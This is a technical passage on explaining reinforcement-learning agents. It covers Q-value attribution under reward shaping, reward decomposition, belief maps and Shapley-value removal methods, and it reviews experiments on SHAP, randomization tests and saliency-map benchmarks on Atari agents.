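Designers sometimes shift Q-values in this way on purpose. Potential-based reward shaping adds extra rewards that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Every move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Almost all of this cancels over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s′), and the second step starts from s′ and so subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting multiplies by γ. If final states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s) from the starting state is left. All the Q-values in a state therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

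Setting Φ to −5 × colour adds 5 × colour to the small agent's Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.9, each move between two states with colour 1 earns an extra 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. If colour stays at 1 forever, the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If colour drops to 0 on the first move, the agent earns the extra 5 on that move.

So two teams could train agents that act identically, one with shaping and one without, and get Q-value attributions that differ by 5 for colour. Both sets of attributions would be complete and correct. The difference is a serious problem for anyone who reads the attributions as reasons for an action, but it is expected if they are read as shares of the predicted return, because the two agents' predicted returns differ.

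### Dividing the value by reward and by time

A Q-value can also be divided among things other than features. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues used to compare actions, splits it by type of reward. In strategy games, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests types such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. If the reward is a sum over types, the Q-value is too:

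Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent learns one function per reward type and chooses the action with the highest total when the functions are summed across types. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), these functions can share the lower layers of a neural network, and researchers first split rewards this way to make learning more efficient. Saulières counts ten works that explain agents by the agents' expected rewards, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

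All the parts have to predict the results of the same policy. Suppose the agent can go left for 10 coins or right for 10 gems. If the coin function predicts the result of going left and the gem function predicts the result of going right, the total is 20, although the agent can collect only 10.

The parts add up to the Q-value itself, with no baseline to choose, because an agent that receives no reward of any type has a return of 0. Nobody has to decide what the agent would do without a feature, either. On the other hand, the parts don't show which features matter, so some researchers combine the two approaches. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* draws a bar for each type of reward and uses saliency maps to show which parts of the input were most important to it. For the small agent, suppose that the 2 × position in Q(left) comes from coins and the position × velocity comes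 from treasure:

| State feature | Coins | Treasure | Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Velocity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The linearity axiom guarantees that the shares in each row add up to the feature's Shapley value for the whole Q-value. The same approach makes shaping easy to recognise. If the designers treat the shaping reward as a separate type, its part is 5 for both actions, so it can't explain why the agent prefers one of them.

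Another option is to split the Q-value by when the rewards arrive, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes. If r₁ is the expected reward on the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on, then

Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This would show whether the small agent's Q(right) of 4 comes from one reward on the next step or from a reward of 0.4 on every step forever. The agent's attribution table can't distinguish between the two.

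*TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of split alongside feature attributions. For the split by type, a language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns the parts separately. A sum check is useful here because if the parts don't add up to the original reward, the new code must contain a mistake.

### Maps of intended outcomes

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, divide the value among future states and actions. For each state and action, their agent keeps a "belief map" H, which lists how often it expects to take each action in each state from then on, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the Q-value:

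Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all pairs of a state s′ and an action a′, and R is the reward for each pair. Khan and colleagues used terms of the same kind in their explanations, but computed them from known rules instead of learning them.

If the vehicle turns right at the first junction, it predicts one right turn there, with a reward of −1, and one left turn at the second junction, with a reward of 9, so the Q-value is −1 + 9 = 8. The predicted counts can also be fractions. If the vehicle predicted a wrong turn at the second junction one time in ten, with a reward of −1, the Q-value would be −1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.

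The agent learns the map alongside its Q-values. In Q-learning, each update moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The map moves by the same fraction towards one visit to (s, a) plus the discounted map of that next action.

Suppose the Q-values and the map both start at zero, and each update moves them halfway to their targets. The vehicle turns left at the second junction and receives 9, so the Q-value for that turn becomes 4.5. The map records 0.5 visits to the turn, which matches because 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The next time the vehicle turns right at the first junction, it receives −1, and the Q-value for that turn becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 4.5) = 1.75. The map records 0.5 visits to the first turn and 0.25 to the second, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 9 is also 1.75.

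Yau and colleagues prove that the two agree after every update, provided that both start at zero and the agent stores its values in a table. They start equal, and each update takes the same weighted average of quantities that already agree, so the result follows by induction. The map therefore shows where the Q-value came from, even when the Q-value is wrong. It can still be a poor forecast, as with the 0.25 visits above, which only reflect unfinished learning.

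The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack the reward also depends on the dealer's hand, so they added four states for the ways a hand can end. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, because both networks start with random weights and so disagree from the beginning. They report that the maps were still useful approximations there, in tasks with at most a few hundred states. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* remarks that nobody had shown this kind of decomposition to work in complex environments.

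Yau and colleagues also prove that if an agent didn't keep a map during training and its environment has more than one optimal policy, no method can reliably recover the agent's expectations from its values. This problem arises at the vehicle's first junction, where the value is 8 whether the policy is to turn right or take the equally long road to the left. They use a similar example with two routes worth 2 each.

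The theorem is narrower than it may sound. Anyone with a simulator can run the trained agent from the first junction and see where it goes. But the agent's actual behaviour may differ from the behaviour its predicted values are based on. Possible causes of a mismatch include differences between the training and test environments, biases in the learning method and the reuse of stored experience.

### Why explain the prediction at all

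Such mismatches are the best reason to explain predictions, because a developer who wants to correct an agent's expectations has to know what they are. Yau and colleagues compare a well-trained blackjack agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience. The second agent stops taking cards too early because, as its belief map shows, it expects to go bust more often than the well-trained agent does. An attribution of its actual returns couldn't have shown this, because the fault is in the agent's expectations.

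Yau and colleagues recommend their maps for debugging, and a similar argument supports attributing a value network's output to features. Velocity lowers the small agent's actual return by 1.5, which reveals a problem. The agent predicts 4 for Q(right) when the true value is 1, and the attribution assigns the whole prediction to velocity. This helps to locate the problem, and a developer would start by checking how the network processes velocity.

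Beechey and colleagues have also found a possible use for prediction attributions, although in 2023 they wrote that attributions of a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance. In a game with two dice, the agent may re-roll either, both or neither. The game ends with probability 0.5 after each action and pays 1 if the dice show at least 10 in total. When the dice show 3 and 6, the prediction shares are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6, and the best policy re-rolls the 3. In every state of this game, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This won't hold everywhere, because the direction on the vehicle's first sign also has a negative share, yet turning the sign round wouldn't shorten the journey.

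Some errors are visible only in the prediction. Suppose nobody has used shaping, but the small agent's network overestimates both Q-values by 5 whenever colour is 1. In a state with colour 1, the error has no effect on the difference between the Q-values, on the action or on the return. But Q-learning trains each Q-value on the best Q-value in the next state, so it will add an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the Q-value of any action that leads from colour 0 to colour 1. That is easily enough to make the agent choose wrongly. Under shaping, the same move earns an extra reward of −4.5, which cancels the added 4.5. An attribution of the Q-values would give colour a share of 5 in both cases, and the developer could then check whether the rewards account for it.

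## How removing a feature changes both checks

A feature's contribution is the difference between the network's output with the feature and without it, but a trained network doesn't define an output for a missing feature. The small agent computes Q(right) as 4 × velocity, so it can't compute Q(right) without a velocity. An explanation method therefore has to substitute some value for the removed feature, and the choice of value affects both the total to be divided and which features get a share.

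### Three ways to fill the gap

As before, v(S) is the Q-value when only the features in S are known. Write x for the state being explained, x_S for the known part of it, and E for an average. There are three common definitions of v(S):

- Fixed removal: v(S) = Q(x_S, x′_rest). Absent features take their values from one reference state x′.
- Marginal removal: v(S) = E[Q(x_S, X_rest)]. Absent features take their values from randomly drawn states, whatever the known features are.
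- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[Q(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only states that match x on the known features.

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". We used fixed removal for the small agent when we set its absent features to 0. All three SVERL games usually use conditional removal.

Marginal removal averages the results of fixed removal over many reference states. Because Shapley values are linear, the Shapley values for marginal removal are the averages of those for each reference state.

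### A colour that copies velocity

Suppose velocity is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the states the small agent visits, and colour always equals velocity. We want to explain Q(right) = 4 × velocity in a state where both are 1. Position doesn't affect Q(right), so we can leave it out.

| | Fixed at 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| v(colour known) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
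| v(velocity known) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| v(both known) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Velocity's share | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour's share | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, velocity is still 0 half the time when the colour is known, so the average stays at 2. Under conditional removal, a colour of 1 matches only states with velocity 1, so the average rises to 4. In the conditional case, whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 1.

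All three attributions are complete. Marginal and conditional removal have the same baseline, so both divide 4 − 2 = 2 among the features, and checking completeness doesn't help choose between them. They differ on input coverage because colour's share is 0 under marginal removal and 1 under conditional removal. An explanation can therefore cover colour even though the network ignores it.

The null-feature axiom does not rule this out. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that Shapley's axiom applies to v, and colour changes v under conditional removal. Credit for an unused feature violates only a stricter axiom, which applies to the network's own function and requires a feature's share to be zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. The rule that an explanation should cover a feature exactly when the model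 uses it needs this stricter axiom.

Conditional removal can also leave out features the network uses. If Q(right) were 4 × velocity − 4 × colour, it would be 0 in every state the agent visits. Conditional removal would attribute zero to both features in all of those states, whereas marginal removal would give velocity +2 and colour −2 in the state where both are 1. The earlier proof that Shapley values cover every used feature assumed fixed reference values, so it doesn't apply to conditional removal.

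### Why the baseline has to stay

The top row of the table contains the baselines. Without a baseline, a Q-value that equals 5 in every state leads to the contradiction described in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*.

None of the three removal methods has this problem. The network outputs 5 whatever values replace the removed features, so the baseline is also 5 and there is no difference to divide among them. The contradiction comes from treating the output without features as 0, which the network would never produce.

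The paper finds another contradiction when the null-feature axiom is made local, so that any feature with no effect near the state being explained must get a share of 0. Suppose a Q-value depends only on position and is 0 below position 0 and 1 from there on, with a baseline below 0. Far above the threshold, small changes in position have no effect, so the local rule gives position a share of 0. But completeness requires the shares to add up to 1.

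With marginal or conditional removal, the baseline also depends on which states the agent visits. If velocity and colour were 1 in 90% of the visited states, the average of Q(right) would be 3.6, leaving 0.4 to divide among the features, even though the network and the state being explained would be the same as before. Two attributions computed from different samples of states can therefore both pass the completeness check and still not be comparable.

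### The case for marginal removal

The main argument for marginal removal is that it reflects what the network does with its inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base this argument on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Setting colour to 1 gives no information about velocity, even if observing that colour is 1 would imply that velocity is 1. They conclude that unconditional averages are the right way to drop a feature.

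This contradicts the theory behind SHAP, which defines v(S) with conditional averages. In practice, parts of SHAP approximate these with unconditional averages. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the unconditional averages are better than the conditional ones, and later attempts to improve the approximation were a mistake. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also prefers marginal removal and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective".

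Sundararajan and Najmi's paper *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional removal is also highly sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive attributions. As an extreme case, suppose a record of an agent's experience contains measurements so precise that no value of any feature occurs twice. Any single feature then identifies exactly one recorded state, so v(S) equals the full Q-value as soon as S contains one feature. The first feature added in each order therefore gets the whole difference from the baseline. All features come first equally often, so they get equal shares, just as they would from the equal-split explainer.

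### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal requires querying the network about states that may never occur. The vehicle that follows road signs never sees a sign that points right and reads 2 miles, but marginal removal uses such a sign to calculate what the vehicle does when it knows only the arrow's direction. Agent B turns right for a right arrow and left for 2 miles, but that description doesn't determine what it does when it sees both.

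Such queries can change the shares a lot. Suppose a second network computes Q(right) as 100 × velocity − 96 × colour. As long as colour copies velocity, this equals 4 × velocity, so the two networks agree in every state the agent visits. Marginal removal gives velocity +50 and colour −48, which add up to 2, as they should. Conditional removal gives each feature 1, as it did for the original network. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, where marginal removal can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

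The attributions 50 and −48 poorly explain why the Q-value is 4 here rather than its usual 2. But a developer can use them to see that Q(right) could jump to 100 or fall to −96 if colour ever stopped matching velocity, which conditional removal would not reveal.

Beechey and colleagues chose conditional removal for SVERL over several alternatives. They reject a fixed placeholder that stands for "unknown", because an agent that never saw the placeholder in training would not have learned to treat it as missing information. They also reject training a new agent without the feature, because learning may fail when part of the state is hidden. Even a successful new agent would be solving a different problem, so its behaviour might be weak evidence about the original agent.

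They support this method with a theorem. Among all policies that see only the known features, the one that averages the agent's action probabilities over matching states has the lowest mean squared error relative to the agent's real policy. The remaining difference therefore measures how much the unknown features are needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The same reasoning applies to Q-values. An observer who sees that colour is 1 should predict a Q(right) of 4, and the marginal average of 2 would be wrong every time.

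For the road signs, conditional removal gives direction and distance equal credit for the turn because either one identifies the junction. This happens even for Agent A, which follows the arrow and never uses the distance. The explanation therefore shows which information is enough to predict the turn, but not which part of the sign the vehicle uses.

Beechey and colleagues concede that marginal removal always gives zero to a feature the policy doesn't use. They consider this less valuable than it looks, because trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so unused features are rare outside contrived examples. That is fair for exact zeros, but the two methods can also disagree about features the network barely uses. Suppose Q(right) is 3.99 × velocity + 0.01 × colour. Marginal removal gives colour 0.005, while conditional removal still gives it 1, 200 times as much. A developer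 looking for inputs to drop would want the smaller number.

### Estimating the conditional average

In the copied-colour example, we knew which states matched. For real data, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* estimates the conditional average by training a separate network on the states the agent visits. The program replaces a random set of features with a value that never occurs, and the network learns to predict the agent's output from the remaining features. When different states look identical after this replacement, the network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of their outputs. The placeholder is acceptable here because this network has learned that it marks a hidden feature.

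The training states should come from the policy being explained. If they come from an earlier version of the agent, the method weights each state by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by that version's probability of taking it. In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, but fresh data from the final policy gave better results.

Another version needs no separate network. At each training step, it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's output in that state. In the same game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of exact averages. Continuous states with many features remain difficult because a record of past experience covers them only sparsely. The paper suggests learning a model of which states the agent visits.

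### When one feature causes another

Neither marginal nor conditional removal accounts for which feature causes which. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features. The first affects the output both directly and through the second, which equals the first plus a term of its own. Marginal removal misses the indirect effect because it samples the second feature independently of the first. Conditional removal includes the indirect effect, but it also gives the second feature credit for information it carries about the first, even though changing the second can't affect the first.

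One proposal is to give credit to each causal link instead of each feature. The shares still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but the user has to supply a graph of what causes what. For the small agent, the credit given to colour would depend on why colour matches velocity. Colour should get no credit if it is a dashboard light that comes on when the vehicle moves. But if it is a traffic light that determines whether the vehicle moves, one could argue that it should get credit even though the network ignores it.

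### Choosing by purpose

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the dispute over unused features the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Chen, Janizek and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the choice depends on whether the attributions should be true to the model or true to the data, and give an example of each.

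Their example of explaining the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether applicants would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and reset up to ten features, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

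The test favours marginal removal almost by construction. The model is linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model the marginal share is

φᵢ = weight of feature i × (its value − its average)

which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature returns to its average. Still, an applicant wants to know what to change, so the test measures the right thing for that purpose.

Their example of explaining the data uses measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model did not use. A biologist uses the model only as a means of finding the genes that matter in the patient.

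Conditional removal can also help reveal bias. In another experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it got credit under conditional removal because it correlates with the inputs. The same approach could show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers deliberately excluded, although they note that a simple correlation analysis could reveal this too.

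Someone debugging an agent is in the bank's position, because they need to explain the agent itself. Marginal removal is the better default for this and for checking input coverage. Its results need closer checking when features are strongly correlated, because large attributions with opposite signs may depend on states that never occur.

### SHAP on six control tasks

*Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested marginal removal on agents trained for six simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft and moving five kinds of robot (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). The agents observe between 8 and 27 features and control between 2 and 8 engines or joints. The SHAP values explain the agents' actions, not the predicted return.

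Engelhardt and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values from a set of recorded states called the background data. KernelSHAP then fits a linear model to the network's outputs for many combinations of present and absent features, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. They recorded ten episodes per task and reduced the data to between 1 and 1,000 background states, either by random sampling or by grouping similar states and using the centre of each group.

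Small background sets worked surprisingly well. With random sampling, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, and five states were enough to bring it below the natural spread of the SHAP values. Clustering was more accurate. The curves fitted for the spacecraft give an error of about 0.05 standard deviations of the action with 100 random states, and about 0.01 with 100 cluster centres. Clustering took minutes at most, while computing the SHAP values could take hours.

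However, they measured the error against SHAP values computed with 1,000 background states. The experiment shows that the estimates stabilize quickly, but not that marginal removal is the right choice, because both sets of values use it and any distortion from impossible states would affect both.

In a second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues compared SHAP values with performance. They measured each feature's importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states and all actions, scaling each action by its standard deviation. They then hid one feature at a time by fixing it at its average, and measured the agent's return over 100 episodes. If the important features are the ones the agent needs, there should be a strong negative correlation between a feature's importance and the return when it is hidden.

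| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Spacecraft | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

The correlation is clear in the two simplest tasks and weaker in the others. Features with low importance were sometimes essential, typically because the robot fell over without them. A small change in an action can topple a robot, so a feature that contributes little to the action can have a large effect on the return.

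The SHAP values use marginal removal, whereas the performance test fixes the hidden feature at its average, so a weak correlation between the two doesn't necessarily mean the SHAP values are wrong. The average can be a misleading substitute. In Swimmer, for example, the robot's front tip swings from side to side, and fixing its angle at the average hid which side it was on. Some episodes went very well, and in others the robot came to a standstill.

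In Hopper, hiding any feature from the trained agent reduced the return drastically, whatever the feature's importance. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new agents with one feature hidden from the start. Most of them reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent that saw every feature. So an agent could learn the task without most of the features, even though the original agent needed them once trained. Retraining without a sensor can therefore show whether a designer could leave it out to save money, while testing the existing agent can show what would happen if the sensor failed.

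## What experiments on trained agents show

Engelhardt and colleagues tested only SHAP, so their results can't show whether another explainer would have done better. Most studies that compare explainers on trained agents use saliency maps and Atari games, where the network receives the screen as a grid of pixels. Some results from the studies below are relevant to completeness and coverage, though none of the studies was designed to test either.

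### Replacing what the network learned

The parameter randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the explainer's maps change. They should change. For example, if a Q-value is w₁ × position + w₂ × velocity, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new explanation.

The randomization test has two versions. The cascading version randomizes the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and computes a new map after each step. The independent version randomizes only one layer at a time, to find which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixels (with and without signs), by structural similarity and by the edges they contain. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer.

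Integrated gradients and gradient times input behaved alike, with identical similarity scores on some networks. Both multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline. The input tends to dominate the product, which is why the outline of the bird stayed visible. Only integrated gradients is complete, so the test evidently doesn't separate explainers by completeness. One reason is that Adebayo and colleagues rescale every map to lie between −1 and 1, which hides the sum. But the unscaled attributions wouldn't help either, because those from integrated gradients add up just as well for a random network as for a trained one.

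Equal split, which is also complete, would fail the randomization test because it gives all features equal shares both before and after randomization, so the rescaled maps are identical. An explainer that ignored the agent and returned new random numbers each time would pass, because two random maps have almost no similarity.

The test could also check input coverage, though none of the studies described here uses it that way. In a network with random weights, practically every input affects every output, so an explainer that left a feature's row empty across many states would almost certainly be missing something the network uses. With a trained network, the row might be empty because the network ignores that feature.

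Yona and Greenfeld object that the task is a confounder in the test, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use for the comparison. A fair test therefore has to vary the task. They erased the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to detect the damage. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation then gave quite different maps for the trained and random networks, although the two maps look alike when the trained network's task is to read the digit.

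They found the same with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both. Plain gradients also passed these tests, so the results don't favor either method. The evidence is a set of example maps for two methods, which shows that a verdict can change with the task but not how often.

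Researchers still run the original test on ordinary photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a new explainer whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. After full randomization, the maps of 100 photographs had an average correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the highlighted regions shared only 4% of their combined area. This is good evidence that the explainer does more than detect edges. However, randomizing all the layers at once can't show whether the maps depend on the output layer specifically, which was the weak point of one explainer for Atari agents.

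### Five explainers on four Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, trained deep Q-networks on Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. This type of agent plays the first two games very well and the other two badly. The five explainers all alter the screen and measure how the network responds:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square with a single colour and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
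- Noise Sensitivity, the method by Greydanus and colleagues that did badly in the chess study, blurs a small circle and records how much all the Q-values change.
- SARFA, as before, looks for changes specific to the chosen action.
- RISE multiplies the screen by many random masks and gives each pixel credit for the Q-values the network outputs when the pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes various combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the results.

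Huber and colleagues ran the cascading randomization test on 1,000 states from each game and plotted the similarity scores as curves instead of listing them. Most of the explainers depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier studies.

LIME and Noise Sensitivity were the exceptions. LIME's maps stayed similar on the measure that compares edges, but not on the other two. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which are the same for a given screen whatever the network's weights, so their borders appear in every map. Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer most directly affects which action the agent takes.

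Noise Sensitivity differs from Occlusion Sensitivity mainly in how it alters the screen and how it calculates importance, so Huber and colleagues changed one at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Changing the formula made the maps depend on the learned weights far more:

- Original formula: ½ × the sum, over all actions, of (Q before − Q after)²
- Replacement: Q before − Q after, for the chosen action only

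With the third action, quit, the small agent's Q-values are 3 for left, 4 for right and 0 for quit when every feature is 1, so it goes right. If randomizing the output layer happens to reverse the sign of Q(right), the Q-values become 3, −4 and 0, and the agent goes left instead.

| Feature set to 0 | Original formula, before and after | Replacement, before (right) | Replacement, after (left) |
|---|---|---|---|
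| Velocity | 8.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Position | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original formula gives both agents the same scores, even though they choose different actions for different reasons, because squaring and summing the changes discards their signs and which actions they affected. Huber and colleagues similarly suggest that the original formula detects a general disturbance in the output layer, while the replacement detects a specific one. They consider this the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism that Noise Sensitivity takes all actions into account.

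This is as close as the benchmark comes to output coverage. Noise Sensitivity merges the columns of the attribution table into one, so its map doesn't show whether it has covered each action. The replacement formula restores separate columns but doesn't make them complete. The scores for left, 3 and 1, add up to 4 instead of 3, as they did with gradient times input.

### Uncovering the screen, most important pixels first

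A random map would pass the randomization test, so Huber and colleagues also used an insertion test, with random maps as the control. The insertion test starts with a fully obscured screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, in the order the map ranks them. At each step, the researchers run the network on the partly uncovered screen and record its output for the action the agent originally chose. The output should rise early if the map ranks the right pixels first, so the score is the area under the curve of these outputs.

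The result depends on what obscures the screen and on which output one records. Huber and colleagues used both black and random pixel values. They recorded either the Q-value, divided by its value for the full screen, or the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. This makes four versions of the test, each of which they ran on 1,000 states per game. The table gives the best explainer in each case, with the score of random maps in brackets:

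| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Noise 0.38 (0.40) |
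| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

In the last column, random maps beat every explainer on Frostbite and Space Invaders, but they beat the best one by only 0.02 in both games. The scores of individual states have standard deviations of about 1.2 in Frostbite and 4 in Space Invaders, so even if the 1,000 states were independent, the averages would have standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.13. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish the best explainer from random maps in either game.

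This is still a poor result, because Huber and colleagues had tuned the explainers on the insertion test itself. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states and kept the ones with the best combined score over all four versions. However, they excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map, which lowered the tuning score for Occlusion Sensitivity. Its best setting scored 6.76 but took 11 seconds, and its best setting within the limit scored 2.33.

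The failure also depended on how the explainers themselves altered the screen. Huber and colleagues repeated the test with gray squares instead of black ones for Occlusion Sensitivity. In Frostbite, the Q-value scores were almost reversed:

| Map | Black screen | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Gray occlusion | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random maps | 0.51 | 0.88 |

SARFA's results changed similarly when it blurred the screen instead of blackening it. Its advantage score with random pixels rose to 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.02 in Space Invaders. It now beat the random maps in both games, though its lead in Space Invaders was about the size of the standard error. With a black screen, both altered explainers fell to roughly the level of random maps. Each map apparently shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of alteration, so an explainer does well when the test removes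 pixels in much the same way as the explainer does.

Results also differed consistently between explaining the value of a state and explaining a choice. SARFA did best on the advantage and Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the Q-value, with Breakout as the main exception. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, whereas all the other explainers regularly highlighted it. The score indicates how well the game is going but, like the fuel tank that added 5 to every Q-value, it needn't favour any particular move.

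The insertion test can't reward completeness. When it records the Q-value, the curve starts at the output for an obscured screen and ends at the output for the full screen, which are Q₀ and Q in the completeness equation. These endpoints are the same for every map, and the path between them depends only on the order in which pixels are revealed. For the small agent's Q(left), Shapley values give (2.5, 0.5, 0) and gradient times input gives (3, 1, 0). Both rank position first and velocity second, so both produce the curve 0, 2, 3, 3, even though only the Shapley values add up to Q − Q₀. FastSVERL's correction wouldn't change the score either, because it adds the same amount to every share and so preserves their order.

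Equal split gives every pixel the same share. If we break the ties at random, it becomes the random-map control, so the benchmark in effect includes an explainer that is complete in every state. With a black screen, the best of the five explainers scored at least about twice as high as this control in all four games, even though none of the five guarantees completeness.

The insertion test is a weak check of coverage. If an explainer leaves out a feature the agent uses, the test will usually insert that feature late, which lowers the score by an amount that depends on how much the feature matters in that state. The average score doesn't show whether the explainer omits the same feature every time.

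### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had tested the conclusions they drew from saliency maps of agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Of these, 40 also proposed what the agent had learned, as someone might conclude that a Breakout agent has learned to aim for a gap in the wall of bricks because the map highlights the gap. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with any further experimental evidence.

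Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form: if a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then change the object and observe what happens.

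Atrey and colleagues made such changes in the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which every object can be adjusted. Most saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which produces screens the game could never display. But moving the bricks produces a valid screen and preserves the feature the claim is about. They tested three claims this way, each with three kinds of saliency map.

The first was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks. To test this, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and in another version also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the maps should have highlighted the tunnel wherever it was. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

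The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along a familiar route it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they held it constant, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, or made it count down from 3,000.

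The agent collected less reward under these changes, typically because it died early. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in normal play. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes.

I think this result partly supports the maps. The agent does worse with a false score, so it uses the score, and an explanation with input coverage has to include it. But the maps did not show how badly a given change to the score would affect the agent.

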